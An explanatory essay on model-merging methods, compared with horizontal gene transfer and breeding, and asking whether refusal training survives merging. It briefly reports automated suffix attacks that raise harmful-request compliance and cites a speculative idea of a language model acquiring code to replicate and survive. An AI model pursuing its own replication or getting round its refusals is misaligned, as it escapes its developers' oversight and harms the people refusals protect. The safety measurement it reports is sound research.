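# Model merging as horizontal inheritance: whether safety behaviour survives and whether model lineages become networks

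## How the weights of different models are merged

Model merging combines the weights of several neural networks arithmetically to make one network, usually without further training. Weights are the numbers that a network learns in training and that determine what it does; a small open language model has about seven billion of them. A developer who has one model for mathematics and another for conversation can combine their weights, position by position, to get a third model of the same size that may do both jobs. The two source models are called the parents, and the merged model is called the child.

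Fine-tuning, the more familiar way to derive a model, trains an existing model further on a narrower set of data. Each new model has a single parent, so a lineage that grows only by fine-tuning branches like a tree. Merging gives a model two or more parents, often from unconnected developers. This resembles horizontal gene transfer in biology, in which genetic material moves between organisms other than from parent to offspring. How close the resemblance is depends on which traits the merged model inherits from its parents. The trait of most interest for safety is refusal, in which a model declines to carry out a harmful request.

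### Base models, task vectors and adapters

Training a language model from scratch is expensive, so most developers start with a base model whose weights someone else has trained and published. Anyone who can download those weights can fine-tune them on medical texts, computer code or conversations, and publish the result. Many of these models are shared through the Hub, a website where the company Hugging Face stores models in repositories. Hugging Face's *Hub documentation* explains how users find, download and upload them. A derived model's page can state where the model came from. Hugging Face distinguishes four relations: a fine-tune, an adapter, a quantized copy (usually the same model at lower numerical precision) and a merge, for which the uploader lists two or more "base models". In the arithmetic of merging, "base model" has a narrower sense and means the common starting point from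 which developers fine-tuned the parent models, against which each parent's changes are measured.

Most merging methods work with those changes. *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2022) introduced the term task vector for them, meaning the fine-tuned model's weights minus the base model's weights. If fine-tuning moved a weight from 0.0410 to 0.0419, its entry in the task vector is +0.0009. The entries tend to be small. *Language Models are Super Mario* (Yu, Yu and colleagues, 2023) found that fine-tuning on examples of a task usually shifts a weight by no more than 0.002.

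Adding a whole task vector to the base model gives back the fine-tuned model. Task vectors become useful when one adds a fraction of a vector, adds several at once, or subtracts one. Ilharco and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 Large, an early OpenAI language model, on toxic internet comments, then subtracted the resulting task vector from the original model. The share of toxic outputs fell from 4.8% to 0.8%, with little loss of fluency. Subtracting a random vector of the same magnitude left the share at 4.8%, so the reduction came from the direction of the change and not from disturbing the weights in general.

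Instead of storing a complete fine-tuned model, many developers publish an adapter, a small separate file of weight changes to add to a base model. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) introduced a widely used type. The method keeps the base weights fixed and restricts the change to each chosen weight matrix W to a product of two thin matrices, B and A, so that the adapted matrix is W + BA. In GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, an unrestricted change to a 12,288 by 12,288 matrix would need about 151 million numbers, while B and A with a width of four need about 98,000 together. For the whole model, the file shrinks from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. Since BA is the difference between the adapted matrix and the original one, an adapter is a compressed task vector. Users can multiply B by A and add the result to the base weights permanently, or use it in a merge like any other task vector.

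### One formula for most methods

Most merging methods share one pattern, which Ma, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *When Skills Meet Safety*, write in a single line:

merged weights = base weights + λ₁ · f(τ₁) + λ₂ · f(τ₂) + …

Here τ₁ and τ₂ are the parents' task vectors, and the mixing weight λ sets how much a parent contributes. The function f is what the method does to a task vector before adding it, and the methods differ mainly in f. Task arithmetic leaves the vector unchanged, TIES trims it and resolves sign conflicts, and DARE deletes random entries and scales up the rest. The notation is slightly loose for TIES, which processes all the task vectors together. The sum is computed separately at each weight position, so the parents must have the same architecture. They normally also need the same base model, for reasons covered in the next sections.

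A model with only four weights is enough to show how three merging methods differ. Suppose one developer fine-tunes it for mathematics and another for chat. The table gives their task vectors, in thousandths, and the change from the base that each method would make in the child.

| | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 | Weight 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics parent's task vector | +0.9 | +0.6 | −0.1 | +0.2 |
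| Chat parent's task vector | +0.1 | −0.4 | +0.8 | +0.2 |
| Child by averaging (λ = ½ each) | +0.5 | +0.1 | +0.35 | +0.2 |
| Child by task arithmetic (λ = 1 each) | +1.0 | +0.2 | +0.7 | +0.4 |
| Child by TIES (larger half kept, λ = 1) | +0.9 | +0.6 | +0.8 | 0 |

### Averaging and spherical interpolation

Linear averaging takes the mean, or a weighted mean, of the parents' weights at each position. It fits the general formula even though it doesn't use task vectors directly, because half of (base + τ₁) plus half of (base + τ₂) equals the base plus half of each task vector. The mixing weights sum to one, so the base is kept in full while each parent's change is multiplied by its mixing weight. In the table, the mathematics parent changed the first weight by +0.9 and the chat parent barely changed it, so the average changes it by only +0.5. An equal average of five parents would keep a fifth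 of each parent's change.

The practice of averaging separately fine-tuned models goes back to *Model soups* (Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022), which fine-tuned one image model 72 times on the same task with different training settings. Developers normally keep the best model from such a search and discard the rest. Averaging all 72 gave 79.97% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard image-recognition test, slightly below the best single model's 80.38%. On five altered versions of the test, the averaged model did better, 51.45% against 47.83%. A "greedy" soup, which adds models one at a time and keeps each only if accuracy on held-out data does not fall, beat the best single model on both the standard and altered tests. Running an averaged model takes no more compute than running one of the originals, whereas running all 72 and combining their answers would take 72 times as much. All 72 models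 were trained for the same task, however, and merging a mathematics model with a chat model is harder because the result must keep two different abilities.

Spherical linear interpolation, or SLERP, treats each parent's weights as an arrow and moves along the arc between the two arrows instead of along the straight line between their tips. If Ω is the angle between them and λ the share of parent B, the merged weights are

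[sin((1 − λ)Ω) / sin Ω] · A + [sin(λΩ) / sin Ω] · B.

Spherical linear interpolation is meant to preserve the length of the weight vectors. The straight-line midpoint of two vectors of length 1 at right angles has length 0.71, while the midpoint of the arc between them still has length 1. Song and Zheng (2026) give this shrinkage as the reason for the method in their survey, *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models*, and add that the benefit diminishes for models that straight-line averaging already merges well. This is usually the case for parents with a common base, because fine-tuning changes the weights so little that the two vectors almost coincide. As the angle Ω between them approaches zero, the formula becomes an ordinary weighted average.

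Results from Goddard, Siriwardhana and colleagues (2024), in *Arcee's MergeKit*, fit that expectation. They merged the chat version of Meta's Llama 2 7B with Meditron-7B, a medical model with the same base. On questions from the US medical licensing examination, the linear average scored 39.1% and SLERP 39.2%, both above the medical parent's 38.4% and the chat parent's 35.9%. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, the two methods scored 48.4% and 48.0%, compared with 46.4% for the chat parent and 33.1% for the medical parent. The comparison did not measure refusal.

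### Task arithmetic

Task arithmetic adds the task vectors, each multiplied by its own λ. The λs need not sum to one, and when both are 1 the child receives each parent's changes at full strength. The first weight in the table then moves by +1.0, further than in either parent, and the fourth, which both developers had moved by +0.2, moves by +0.4. Changes still cancel where the parents moved a weight in opposite directions, so the second weight ends up close to its base value.

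Adding task vectors at full strength is possible but not necessarily advisable, because each one moves the child's weights further from any that a developer has trained. Ilharco and colleagues chose λ by testing candidate values on held-out data. Across eight image-classification tasks, merges of two task vectors kept on average 98.9% of the specialists' accuracy, and the best merge of all eight kept 91.2%. They also searched the Hub for outside task vectors compatible with T5-base, a Google text model, and found 427 candidates. Adding the best of these to models they had already fine-tuned raised average scores on four language tasks from 78.1 to 78.6. The gain was small, but it required none of the outside models' training data.

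### TIES

Yadav, Tam and colleagues (2023), in *TIES-Merging*, started from two ways in which such sums go wrong. A change that matters greatly to one parent can drown among incidental changes from the others, and parents can disagree about the direction in which a weight should move. The name abbreviates "trim, elect sign and merge", and the method has three steps:

1. Trim. In each task vector, keep the entries with the largest magnitude and set the others to zero. Yadav and colleagues found that the top 20% were enough to preserve a specialist's performance.
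2. Elect a sign. At each position, add up what remains. The sign of the total becomes the sign for that position.
3. Merge. At each position, average only the non-zero entries that have the elected sign, then multiply by λ and add the result to the base.

Because this example has only four weights, it keeps half of each vector's entries instead of a fifth. Trimming turns the mathematics vector into (0.9, 0.6, 0, 0) and the chat vector into (0, −0.4, 0.8, 0). At the second position the total is +0.2, so TIES chooses the positive sign, and the child gets the mathematics parent's full +0.6 and nothing from the chat parent. If the chat model's refusal depended on that −0.4, the child would lose that change and get a larger one in the opposite direction. Both parents had the same small change at the fourth position, but trimming removed it. Where two entries survive and agree, TIES averages them,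 so a shared change of +0.5 stays at +0.5, whereas task arithmetic would double it.

The second step of TIES weighs the magnitude of the parents' entries when choosing each sign, although accounts of the method, including Song and Zheng's, often call it a majority vote. One parent with large changes can therefore outweigh several with small ones. If three parents had entries of +0.9, −0.2 and −0.3, the elected sign would be positive even though two of the three entries are negative.

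Yadav and colleagues set defaults for TIES for users without held-out data, keeping the largest 20% of values in each task vector and setting λ = 1. In their multi-task merges, these defaults usually did better than the alternatives but scored well below the separate specialist models. For ViT-B/32, an image model, the specialists averaged 90.5, while the merged models scored 72.4 with TIES, 65.8 with plain averaging and 60.4 with task arithmetic at λ = 0.4. For T5-base, task arithmetic beat TIES by 73.2 to 69.7. In the medical merge of Goddard and colleagues, TIES did worse than both kinds of averaging and, at 45.0% on MMLU, worse than the chat parent. The number of parents may explain part of the difference. The medical merge had two, but sign conflicts multiply as more models are merged, and Song and Zheng say the main advantage of TIES is in merges of more than three task vectors.

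### DARE

DARE ("drop and rescale"), a method from Yu and colleagues, prepares task vectors for merging. It sets each entry to zero with probability p, regardless of the entry's size, and multiplies the remaining entries by 1/(1 − p). With p = 0.5, it removes half of the entries on average and doubles the rest. If it happened to remove the second and third entries of the mathematics vector from the table, the result would be (1.8, 0, 0, 0.4).

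The rescaling works because most layers multiply each input by a weight and add up many such products. An entry of size d is kept with probability 1 − p and then rescaled to d/(1 − p), so its expected value and its expected contribution to the sum are unchanged. Any single entry may be far off, but over thousands of terms the errors tend to cancel. Yu and colleagues could delete 90% of the entries with little loss of performance, and 99% in a model of 70 billion weights. Without the rescaling, deleting 30% or 40% already visibly hurt performance. Deleting just 10% of the complete weights, rather than of the changes, ruined the models. DARE also failed after long further pre-training on new text, which moved weights by around 0.03.

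DARE thins each parent's vector before averaging, task arithmetic or TIES merges them. The thinned vectors rarely overlap, since at p = 0.9 both parents keep the entry at a given position only about once in a hundred. Suppose in the four-weight example that chance removes the first and fourth entries of the chat vector, leaving (0, −0.8, 1.6, 0). The equal average of the two thinned vectors is then (0.9, −0.4, 0.8, 0.2), in which each weight has one parent's change at its original size. A different random draw would give a different mix of the parents' changes. In Yu and colleagues' tests, using DARE and task arithmetic to merge a 13-billion-weight mathematics model with a general instruction-following model raised its score on school mathematics problems by 3.18%. The merge needed only ordinary processors and no retraining.

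These methods from 2022 to 2024 are still in common use. Song and Zheng describe merging as a mainstream part of language-model development and organize much of the newer work around these methods. DELLA, for instance, modifies DARE by considering the size of each change when choosing which to delete, instead of deleting at random. Other methods estimate how much each weight matters to a parent model and give important weights more influence in the merge, but they need sample data that the person doing the merge may not have.

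### Layer stacking and the tools

A language model is a sequence of layers, each of which passes its output to the next. Layer stacking, which users call "FrankenMerging", copies whole layers from two or more models and places them one after another, so the child has more layers than any of its parents. The general formula does not cover this method because it involves no arithmetic on weights. Goliath-120b is a popular model made this way, and the developers of SOLAR-10.7B used layer stacking as a first step before further training. Because the child has several parents, the Hub's ancestry records can show it like any other merge.

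The usual tool for all these methods is MergeKit, which Goddard and colleagues describe. The user writes a short text file that names the parents, the method and the mixing weights. MergeKit loads only the parts of the models it needs at each moment, so a laptop without a graphics processor can merge large models. In a web version, the user enters the recipe and a Hugging Face login, and the program uploads the child directly to the Hub. The procedure does not require the user to test the child or to know how the parents were trained.

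### Refusal and its measurement

A language model that has only been pretrained on a large body of text continues whatever text it receives. Developers fine-tune it into a chat model by training it on example conversations, including harmful requests followed by polite refusals. They commonly then train it on judgements, made by people or other models, of which of two answers is better. This training teaches the model to refuse by changing its weights, just as other training teaches it mathematics, so a merge can weaken or cancel either ability.

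The choice of base model affects how much refusal training the merged model inherits. In the medical merge, the base was the original Llama 2, before chat training, so refusal lay in the chat parent's task vector and an average would pass on only part of that change. Passing on half of the change would not necessarily preserve half of the refusals, because behaviour does not vary in proportion to the weights. Ma and colleagues study merges in which the base is a finished chat model and the user adds the task vector of a skill. The merged model then inherits all of the chat model's refusal training, unless the added vector disrupts it.

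Researchers measure refusal by the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that a model carries out in a test, so a lower rate is safer. Ma and colleagues gave each model 400 requests from HarmBench, a public collection, and had two separate classifier programs read every answer. An answer counted as a success for the attacker only if both classifiers judged it unsafe. When they checked 100 answers themselves, they agreed with this rule on 84. Before any merging, three chat models differed widely, with rates of 0.17 for Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, 0.20 for Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and 0.48 for Mistral-7B-Instruct.

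The measured compliance rate varies greatly with how hard the tester tries. Ma and colleagues cite earlier findings that refusal depends mainly on the first few words of an answer, so an attacker who gets a model past those words may meet little further resistance. On a sample of 50 requests, they compared the fixed wording with an automated attack, which searches for a string of characters that makes the model comply when added after the request. The attack barely changed Llama's rate, from 0.20 to 0.22, but doubled Qwen's, from 0.24 to 0.48.

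A merged model can also have a low attack success rate because the merge damaged it so badly that it can no longer follow instructions, whether harmful or useful. Ma and colleagues therefore report a capability score, such as accuracy on school mathematics problems, beside each attack success rate.

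## Which biological process merging resembles

Organisms ordinarily pass on genes when they reproduce, which biologists call vertical inheritance. A bacterium reproduces by copying its DNA and splitting in two, so with vertical inheritance alone it would have only its single parent's genes, apart from copying errors. Horizontal gene transfer is the movement of genetic material between organisms by any other route, and it can give a cell a gene from a different line of descent. When the cell divides, its daughter cells usually inherit the new gene vertically along with the others.

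Horizontal gene transfer, sexual reproduction and hybridisation all combine material from separate lineages, as merging does. Which of these processes merging resembles depends on the kind of merge.

### Horizontal gene transfer in bacteria

Bacteria exchange genes by three main routes. In conjugation, one living cell passes DNA to another by direct contact. This DNA is usually a plasmid, a small ring separate from the chromosome. The donor sends one strand of the ring and rebuilds it, so both cells end up with a complete plasmid. In transformation, a cell takes up loose DNA from its surroundings, often from cells that have died. Frederick Griffith reported this effect in 1928, after he injected mice with live harmless pneumococci mixed with heat-killed dangerous ones. Mice died, and he recovered live dangerous bacteria from them. In transduction, a virus that infects bacteria accidentally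 packs some of its host's DNA into a new virus particle, which carries it into another cell.

Antibiotic resistance is the standard example of horizontal inheritance. Many resistant bacteria make an enzyme that breaks down penicillin, and the gene for this enzyme is often on a plasmid. In 1959 researchers in Japan showed that resistance could pass from one species of bacterium to another. A strain can therefore become resistant in a single step, without the right mutations occurring in its own line. The gene also depends little on its new host, because the enzyme destroys the drug by itself and nearly all organisms use the same genetic code.

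LMU Munich's *How bacteria domesticate foreign DNA* (2026) explains that horizontal transfer lets microbes acquire new traits quickly, but that foreign genes can also be disruptive. Many bacteria have enzymes that cut up incoming DNA, which limits how much of it becomes established.

### Other ways to combine lines of descent

Sexual reproduction is vertical inheritance from two parents. Each parent contributes about half of the child's genes, and the child is a new individual, not an altered version of either parent. Most animals and many plants have two copies of each gene and pass on one of them, so a child receives each gene whole.

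Hybridisation is sexual reproduction between different species or clearly distinct populations, as when a horse and a donkey produce a mule. Introgression follows if hybrids and their descendants keep breeding with one of the two original species over many generations. The other species' share of the genome halves on average each generation, until only scattered pieces remain. This is why people whose ancestors lived outside Africa have around 2% Neanderthal DNA. The result looks like horizontal transfer, with a little foreign DNA in an otherwise ordinary genome, but that DNA passed from parent to offspring at every step.

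"Horizontal" has a separate meaning in the study of culture. In a 1981 book, Luigi Luca Cavalli-Sforza and Marcus Feldman set out a mathematical theory of cultural transmission, which spreads knowledge or behaviour rather than DNA. They called transmission vertical when children learn from their parents, oblique when they learn from other adults of the parents' generation, and horizontal when members of the same generation learn from one another, as when schoolchildren pick up slang from classmates. In genetics, horizontal transfer doesn't depend on generation, so a gene that passes from an old bacterium to an unrelated young one has still moved horizontally.

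### Testing the analogy

Five features characterise a typical case of horizontal gene transfer, and each is a premise that the comparison with merging needs:

- Material passes between contemporaries, neither of which is the other's ancestor.
- The recipient keeps its identity.
- Only a part of the donor's material moves.
- The part works in its new host.
- Distant lineages can exchange material.

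Most merges satisfy the requirement that material passes between contemporaries. A developer who merges a mathematics model with a chat model combines two finished models, and usually neither descends from the other. "Contemporary" has a loose meaning here, because a developer can merge a new model with one released years earlier, much as a bacterium can take up DNA from a dead cell.

It is harder to judge whether a merged model is still one of its parents with something added. After conjugation, the recipient is the same cell with an extra plasmid. A merge usually leaves both parents' files unchanged and writes a third, so strictly speaking neither parent receives anything. The child may still be recognisable as one of them, but comparing complete sets of weights does not settle this, because fine-tuning moves weights so little that the child of two models with the same base is close to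 both. The comparison has to use the parents' changes from the base, or the child's behaviour.

Merging methods differ in how much they transfer from each parent. A resistance plasmid may add a hundred or so genes to the about 4,300 in a common laboratory strain of the bacterium *E. coli*, whereas plain averaging uses every weight of both parents. TIES by default uses only the largest fifth of each parent's changes. *Beyond Learning* (2026) goes much further with a procedure called model transplant, which replaces selected weight matrices in a target model with the matrices from the same positions in a source model. The selection depends on how strongly the layers respond to input. Embeddings, normalisation layers and output layers stay the same, and no training follows, so any change in performance comes from the transplanted matrices. Bacteria do something similar when a stretch of incoming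 DNA replaces the matching stretch of the chromosome.

A gene is also either present or absent, whereas averaging can pass on all of a parent's changes at reduced strength, as in the old idea of blending inheritance.

Whether a part works in its new host depends on how much it relies on its surroundings. *Evolutionary Developmental Biology Can Serve as the Conceptual Foundation* (2025) argues that the learned parts of neural networks are poor candidates for exchange. Living things can often reuse a process in a new place because only a simple signal connects it to the rest of the organism, which biologists call weak linkage. In a neural network, each signal reaches hundreds or thousands of other units through finely adjusted weights. If two networks have each learned to detect an object and then act on the detection, one cannot simply connect the first network's detector to the second's action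 stage, because the detector's output matches the input weights of its own network's action stage.

This argument applies most strongly to networks trained separately from scratch. Two models fine-tuned from the same base still have nearly the same connecting weights, so the later layers of one can usually use the output of the other's earlier layers. This is largely why merging needs a shared base.

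Experiments on language models support a limited form of transfer. *MERGE³* (2025) merged models trained for mathematics with models trained for particular languages. To check whether the gains came only from adapting to the format of the test questions, it also merged an Italian model with itself and tested the result on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. If the format explained the gains, the self-merged model should also have improved, but its score fell. This is evidence that the mathematics model supplied the skill, but it is not a strong control, because an ordinary average of a model with itself is the same model. Any change in the score must come from other steps, such as deleting or rescaling entries, or from noise in the test.

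A merged model may inherit skills from both parents without being able to combine them. *Merging Language and Domain Specific Models* (2025) examined merges intended to give a Japanese model medical knowledge. The merged models often did well on general Japanese tests and on PubMedQA, which has English questions about medical research. But on JMedBench, which tests medicine in Japanese, most did significantly worse than the Japanese model that had no specialist training. They also acquired hardly any of the technical vocabulary. They had general Japanese from one parent and medical knowledge from the other, but mostly could not use the medical knowledge in Japanese. A resistance gene does not face this problem, because its enzyme does not have to work with a second new ability.

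Merging differs most from gene transfer in how distantly related the sources can be. Genes pass between very distantly related bacteria, and between bacteria and archaea, a separate domain of single-celled life, although close relatives exchange them more easily. Ordinary weight averaging cannot combine models with different architectures, and merges between models built on different base models usually fail without extra steps, so in this respect merging is more like breeding within a species. Some newer methods can combine models of different widths and depths by first translating the weights into a common form, but most merges on the Hub use the simpler methods.

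### Five hard cases

The table compares five operations that people call merging or that closely resemble it. It omits the premise about distant lineages because all five normally require models with matching architectures and a shared base.

| Operation | Between contemporaries? | Recipient keeps its identity? | Only a part moves? | Works in the new host? | Closest process |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
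| Equal average of two full models | Yes | No | No | Often | Sexual reproduction |
| Task vector added to a chat model | Yes | Yes, at a low mixing weight | Only the changes | Often | Gene transfer |
| Adapter moved to a different model | Yes | Yes | Yes | Sometimes | Gene transfer by plasmid |
| Stacked layers | Yes | Depends on the proportions | Yes, whole layers | Often needs more training | Neither; some features of hybrid plants |
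| Fine-tuned model averaged into its own base | No | Mostly | Half of each change | Usually | Neither |

Averaging two models equally most resembles sexual reproduction, because neither parent is the host and the result is a new model. But an animal inherits each gene whole from one parent or the other, while an average halves each change that only one parent made. DARE comes closer to biological shuffling, because its random deletions often leave a position with a change from only one parent. Unlike animal reproduction, merging can also combine more than two parents, and Wortsman and colleagues averaged 72 models at once.

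Adding a task vector to a chat model resembles gene transfer more closely. Suppose the chat model and a mathematics model share a base. The child is then

chat model + λ · (mathematics model − base).

The merge keeps all of the chat model's own changes and adds only what the mathematics model learned after leaving the shared base. In the four-weight example from the previous section, the chat parent's changes were +0.1, −0.4, +0.8 and +0.2. With λ = 0.3, the child's changes are +0.37, −0.22, +0.77 and +0.26, and it is still recognisably the chat model. With λ = 1, the child is the base plus both task vectors at full strength. Adding the chat vector to the mathematics model would give exactly the same child, so there is no longer a distinction between host and donor. The merge therefore has a direction, as gene transfer does, only when the parents contribute unequally.

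*Merge and Conquer* (2026) shows why a developer might want a directional merge. It explores merging as a way to teach an instruction-following model a language with little training data. Training such a model in the usual way would take a lot of computing power and many examples of instructions in that language, and few communities have both. The developer wants to add one ability and keep the rest, as does a biologist who uses transformation to insert a gene into a laboratory bacterium.

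An adapter is the closest thing in machine learning to a plasmid, because a user can load, remove or replace it without altering the model itself. Adding its changes permanently to the weights resembles how some plasmids join the chromosome. Plasmids often carry genes for their own transfer, though, while an adapter spreads only when someone downloads it.

The comparison applies only when the adapter moves to a model other than the one it was trained on. An adapter used with its original base is a compact fine-tune, and the adapted model has one parent. Loading an adapter trained on a base model onto a chat model from the same base transfers material between lineages. Shenaj (2026) draws a similar distinction in the lecture slides *Model Merging & Patching*, describing merging as combining several models, typically with changes to all the weights, and patching as changing one model, often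 locally. LoRA counts as patching in this scheme, while task vectors can serve either purpose.

Layer stacking has the most gene-like units because it copies whole layers unchanged. But the child often has more layers than either parent and may contain large blocks from both, so it is hard to say which parent is the host. The child may also need further training, as SOLAR-10.7B did. *Evolutionary Model Merge*, a summary of work by the Japanese company Sakana AI, describes automating the choice of layers with an evolutionary algorithm, which searches over the order in which data passes through the layers of different models and over ordinary mixing weights. The resulting Japanese model could also solve mathematics problems, although its parents had been trained for unrelated purposes.

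Stacking layers resembles some plant hybrids more than it resembles gene transfer or ordinary sexual reproduction. Bread wheat keeps the genomes of three ancestral grasses side by side, with two sets of chromosomes from each, and a stacked model partly does the same. Model transplant, which replaces a few matrices and leaves the model the same size, is closer to gene transfer.

Averaging a fine-tuned model with its own base resembles neither process. The child equals the base plus half of the task vector, so it keeps half of the weight change from fine-tuning. Developers do this to keep some of a new skill while recovering abilities that fine-tuning damaged. In a backcross, breeders cross an offspring with one of its parents, but that offspring also carries genes from a second parent, which the fine-tuned model lacks. However, if the uploader lists both models on the Hub, the merge may look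 like it joins two lineages.

### The comparisons that researchers draw

Researchers who study merging mostly compare it with sex and breeding. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) studied the recorded family relationships of 1.86 million models on Hugging Face in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*. They treat fine-tuning as asexual reproduction, because each fine-tuned model has one parent, and suggest that merging is "a form of sexual reproduction with two or more parents". They also describe merges as marriages between families.

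This comparison is based on the number of parents, which reveals little about what a child inherits. Laufer and colleagues treat the text of each model's public record, including its licence, languages and type of task, as its "DNA". This record can show whether a child has kept its parent's licence, but not whether it has kept its parent's refusals. The researchers also left merges out of their analysis of inheritance, partly because merges are much rarer than other ways of deriving a model. The asexual model fitted imperfectly even for fine-tuning, because two fine-tunes of the same parent resembled each other more than they resembled the parent. Random mutation would produce the opposite pattern, so developers' changes must tend in the same direction.

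Hu, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Model Kinship for Merging Large Language Models*, compare repeated merging with artificial selection, in which a breeder chooses which plants or animals reproduce. Their procedure starts with several fine-tuned models and merges every pair. It then scores the merged models, adds them to the pool and merges the best few models in the pool, repeating these steps until the list of best models stops changing. Similarly, a breeder who wants a tall, fruitful plant crosses tall plants with fruitful ones and keeps the best offspring.

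People working without a common plan had already produced long chains of merges. Hu and colleagues traced one line of ancestry of a popular merged model, YamshadowExperiment28-7B, through 14 successive merges. A model called MBX-7B-v3 entered at the fifth merge and again at the seventh. If each merge mixed its parents equally, MBX-7B-v3 made up half of the fifth child, a quarter of the sixth and five-eighths of the seventh, counting only these direct contributions. Repeated crossing of this kind is the mechanism behind introgression, and breeders use it to strengthen one parent's contribution.

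Hu and colleagues also found that repeated merging eventually stops producing better models, which they liken to inbreeding depression, the decline in health that follows when close relatives breed. The comparison fits only partly because inbred animals often suffer from inheriting the same harmful gene variant from both parents, whereas merging two nearly identical models just produces another nearly identical model. In the main experiment, when the procedure merged only the top scorers, the best average score was 68.72 in the second generation, 68.59 in the third and 68.53 in the fourth, which is closer to a standstill than to a decline. A variant that also merged the best model with a less similar one kept improving slightly and reached 69.13 in the fifth generation. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that genes and weights work differently, and in their conclusion they compare merging to hybridisation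 only "to some extent".

Evolutionary algorithms use reproductive terms for computing steps. *EvoMerge* (2024) selects pairs of models, combines them by SLERP, TIES or DARE (crossover), and makes small changes to the children (mutation). It chooses pairs partly at random to preserve variety and may exempt the best models from mutation so that a bad generation does not lose them. In biology, crossover is an exchange of segments between paired chromosomes. SLERP exchanges no segments, so the word describes the step's role in the algorithm better than what happens to the weights. Sakana AI's *Competition and Attraction Improve Model Fusion* borrows from ecology and describes many specialised models that compete, cooperate and combine their traits.

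The term "horizontal gene transfer" has been used in writing about AI, but for something other than merging. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* (2026), which discusses a paper on AI systems that could undergo Darwinian evolution, notes that bacteria can copy resistance genes that other lineages have already evolved instead of waiting for mutations of their own. It suggests that a language model might likewise work out which functions it needs to replicate and survive, then find and incorporate program code that provides them. The reason for the comparison also applies to merging, since a developer who merges in a mathematics model gets a skill that someone else has already produced.

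*Evolvable AI* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry) distinguishes two ways AI might evolve. In "breeder" scenarios, people decide what counts as success and control reproduction, while in "ecosystem" scenarios, selection arises from an open environment. Merging on the Hub resembles both, because a person chooses the parents of each merge but no one directs the population as a whole.

HUN-REN, a Hungarian research network, adds in its announcement of the paper that evolvable AI could inherit "acquired" traits, which organisms generally cannot. Merging already allows this, because it can pass a mathematical skill learned in training to a child model through the weights. A person who learns mathematics does not pass the skill on through DNA. Horizontal gene transfer is the closer parallel on this point, because a bacterium can pass a gene it acquired during its life to its descendants.

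### Passing on behaviour without weights

Some accounts of merging include distillation, which copies no weights. *Recent Advances in Generative AI and Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, lists both "parameter averaging" and "knowledge distillation" as techniques for integrating the knowledge of several models. Distillation trains one model, the student, to imitate another, the teacher. Developers record the teacher's answers to a large set of prompts, or the probabilities it assigns to each possible next word, and then adjust the student's weights until it produces similar results. A simpler variant fine-tunes a model on text that another model has written.

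A student model can learn to refuse harmful requests through distillation if the training examples contain refusals. In a merge, the same behaviour would arrive as a change to particular weights. Distillation requires training, but the teacher and student can have different architectures and need no common base. Access to the teacher's answers can be enough, so developers can distil a model that its owner never released for download, whereas merging requires a copy of each parent's weights.

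Distillation is closer to cultural transmission than to gene transfer, because the student learns its behaviour from examples. In Cavalli-Sforza and Feldman's terms, it would be horizontal when the teacher and student belong to the same generation, and oblique when the teacher belongs to an earlier generation but is not the student's parent. Merging is horizontal only in the genetic sense. The Hub's four categories of derived model do not separately identify a teacher, so a distilled model can get much of its behaviour from a model that is not recorded as its parent.

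A developer can also use both processes on the same model. FuseChat, a method that Hu and colleagues mention, first distils the knowledge of chat models with different architectures into several models with one architecture, then merges their weights. One of the original chat models supplies the starting weights for the intermediate models, so it contributes both weights and behaviour to the final model, while the others contribute only behaviour.

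## Which models can be merged, and how relatedness affects the result

Merging combines two models' weights position by position, so the result is useful only if the weight at each position has the same function in both models. Models fine-tuned from the same base usually meet this condition, but models from separate training runs almost never do, even if they have the same architecture and training data and perform equally well.

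### Two networks that compute the same function

The hidden units of a neural network, the small processing elements between its input and output, have no natural order. A network with two hidden units shows why this matters for merging. Each unit multiplies the input, a single number x, by an incoming weight and passes on the result if it is positive, or zero otherwise. The network multiplies each unit's output by an outgoing weight and adds the two products. Parent B is a copy of parent A in which the two units have swapped places, along with their weights.

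| | Unit 1: incoming, outgoing | Unit 2: incoming, outgoing | Output for x = 3 | Output for x = −3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parent A | +1, 2 | −1, 1 | 6 | 3 |
| Parent B | −1, 1 | +1, 2 | 6 | 3 |
| Average of A and B | 0, 1.5 | 0, 1.5 | 0 | 0 |

In parent A, unit 1 handles positive inputs and unit 2 handles negative ones. In parent B the roles are reversed, but both parents give the same output for every input. Averaging their weights cancels +1 against −1, so the child always outputs zero. If the developer swaps B's units back before averaging, B's weights become identical to A's and the child computes the same function as its parents.

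Permutation symmetry means that a network's units can be reordered without changing the function it computes. *Permutation-Based Pre-trained Model Merging via Reciprocal Orthogonality* (Ito, Chijiwa and Kumagai, 2026) gives the general rule. If a layer has incoming weights W and the next layer has weights V, a permutation matrix P (a table of zeros and ones that shuffles the units) turns W into PW and V into VPᵀ. Since PᵀP leaves the order of the units unchanged, the two changes cancel. A layer of n units has n! possible orders, which is about 3.6 million for ten units, and a network with two such layers has about 13 trillion equivalent versions. Training from random starting weights reaches one of these versions by chance, so two separate runs will in practice never end with their units in the same order.

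### Why a shared base helps

Fine-tuning usually changes a base model's weights only slightly, so a unit that responds to a certain pattern in the base model will normally still respond to it in every fine-tuned version. Averaging the weights of two such versions therefore mostly combines units that respond to the same patterns. Song and Zheng call shared pretraining the single most important factor in whether language models can be merged by interpolating their weights.

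They also give a formula for how closeness protects a merge. Training works by reducing the loss, a number that measures a model's errors. If d is the distance between the two parents' weights and L is a limit on how sharply the slope of the loss can change, then

loss of the average − average of the parents' losses ≤ (L / 8) · d².

Halving the distance between the parents cuts the largest possible damage to a quarter. Because the formula gives only an upper limit, very close parents are guaranteed to merge well, but distant ones may merge well too. Nobody knows L precisely for a large network, so the formula is better at explaining why closer parents tend to merge well than at predicting how a particular merge will turn out.

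To measure the damage from merging, researchers compute the loss at points along a straight line from one parent's weights to the other's. The largest rise in loss is called the loss barrier. If both parents have a loss of 2.0 and the worst point between them has 2.3, the barrier is 0.3. Two models have linear mode connectivity if the barrier is close to zero. An equal average is the midpoint of this line, so a large rise in loss there means the merged model performs worse than its parents.

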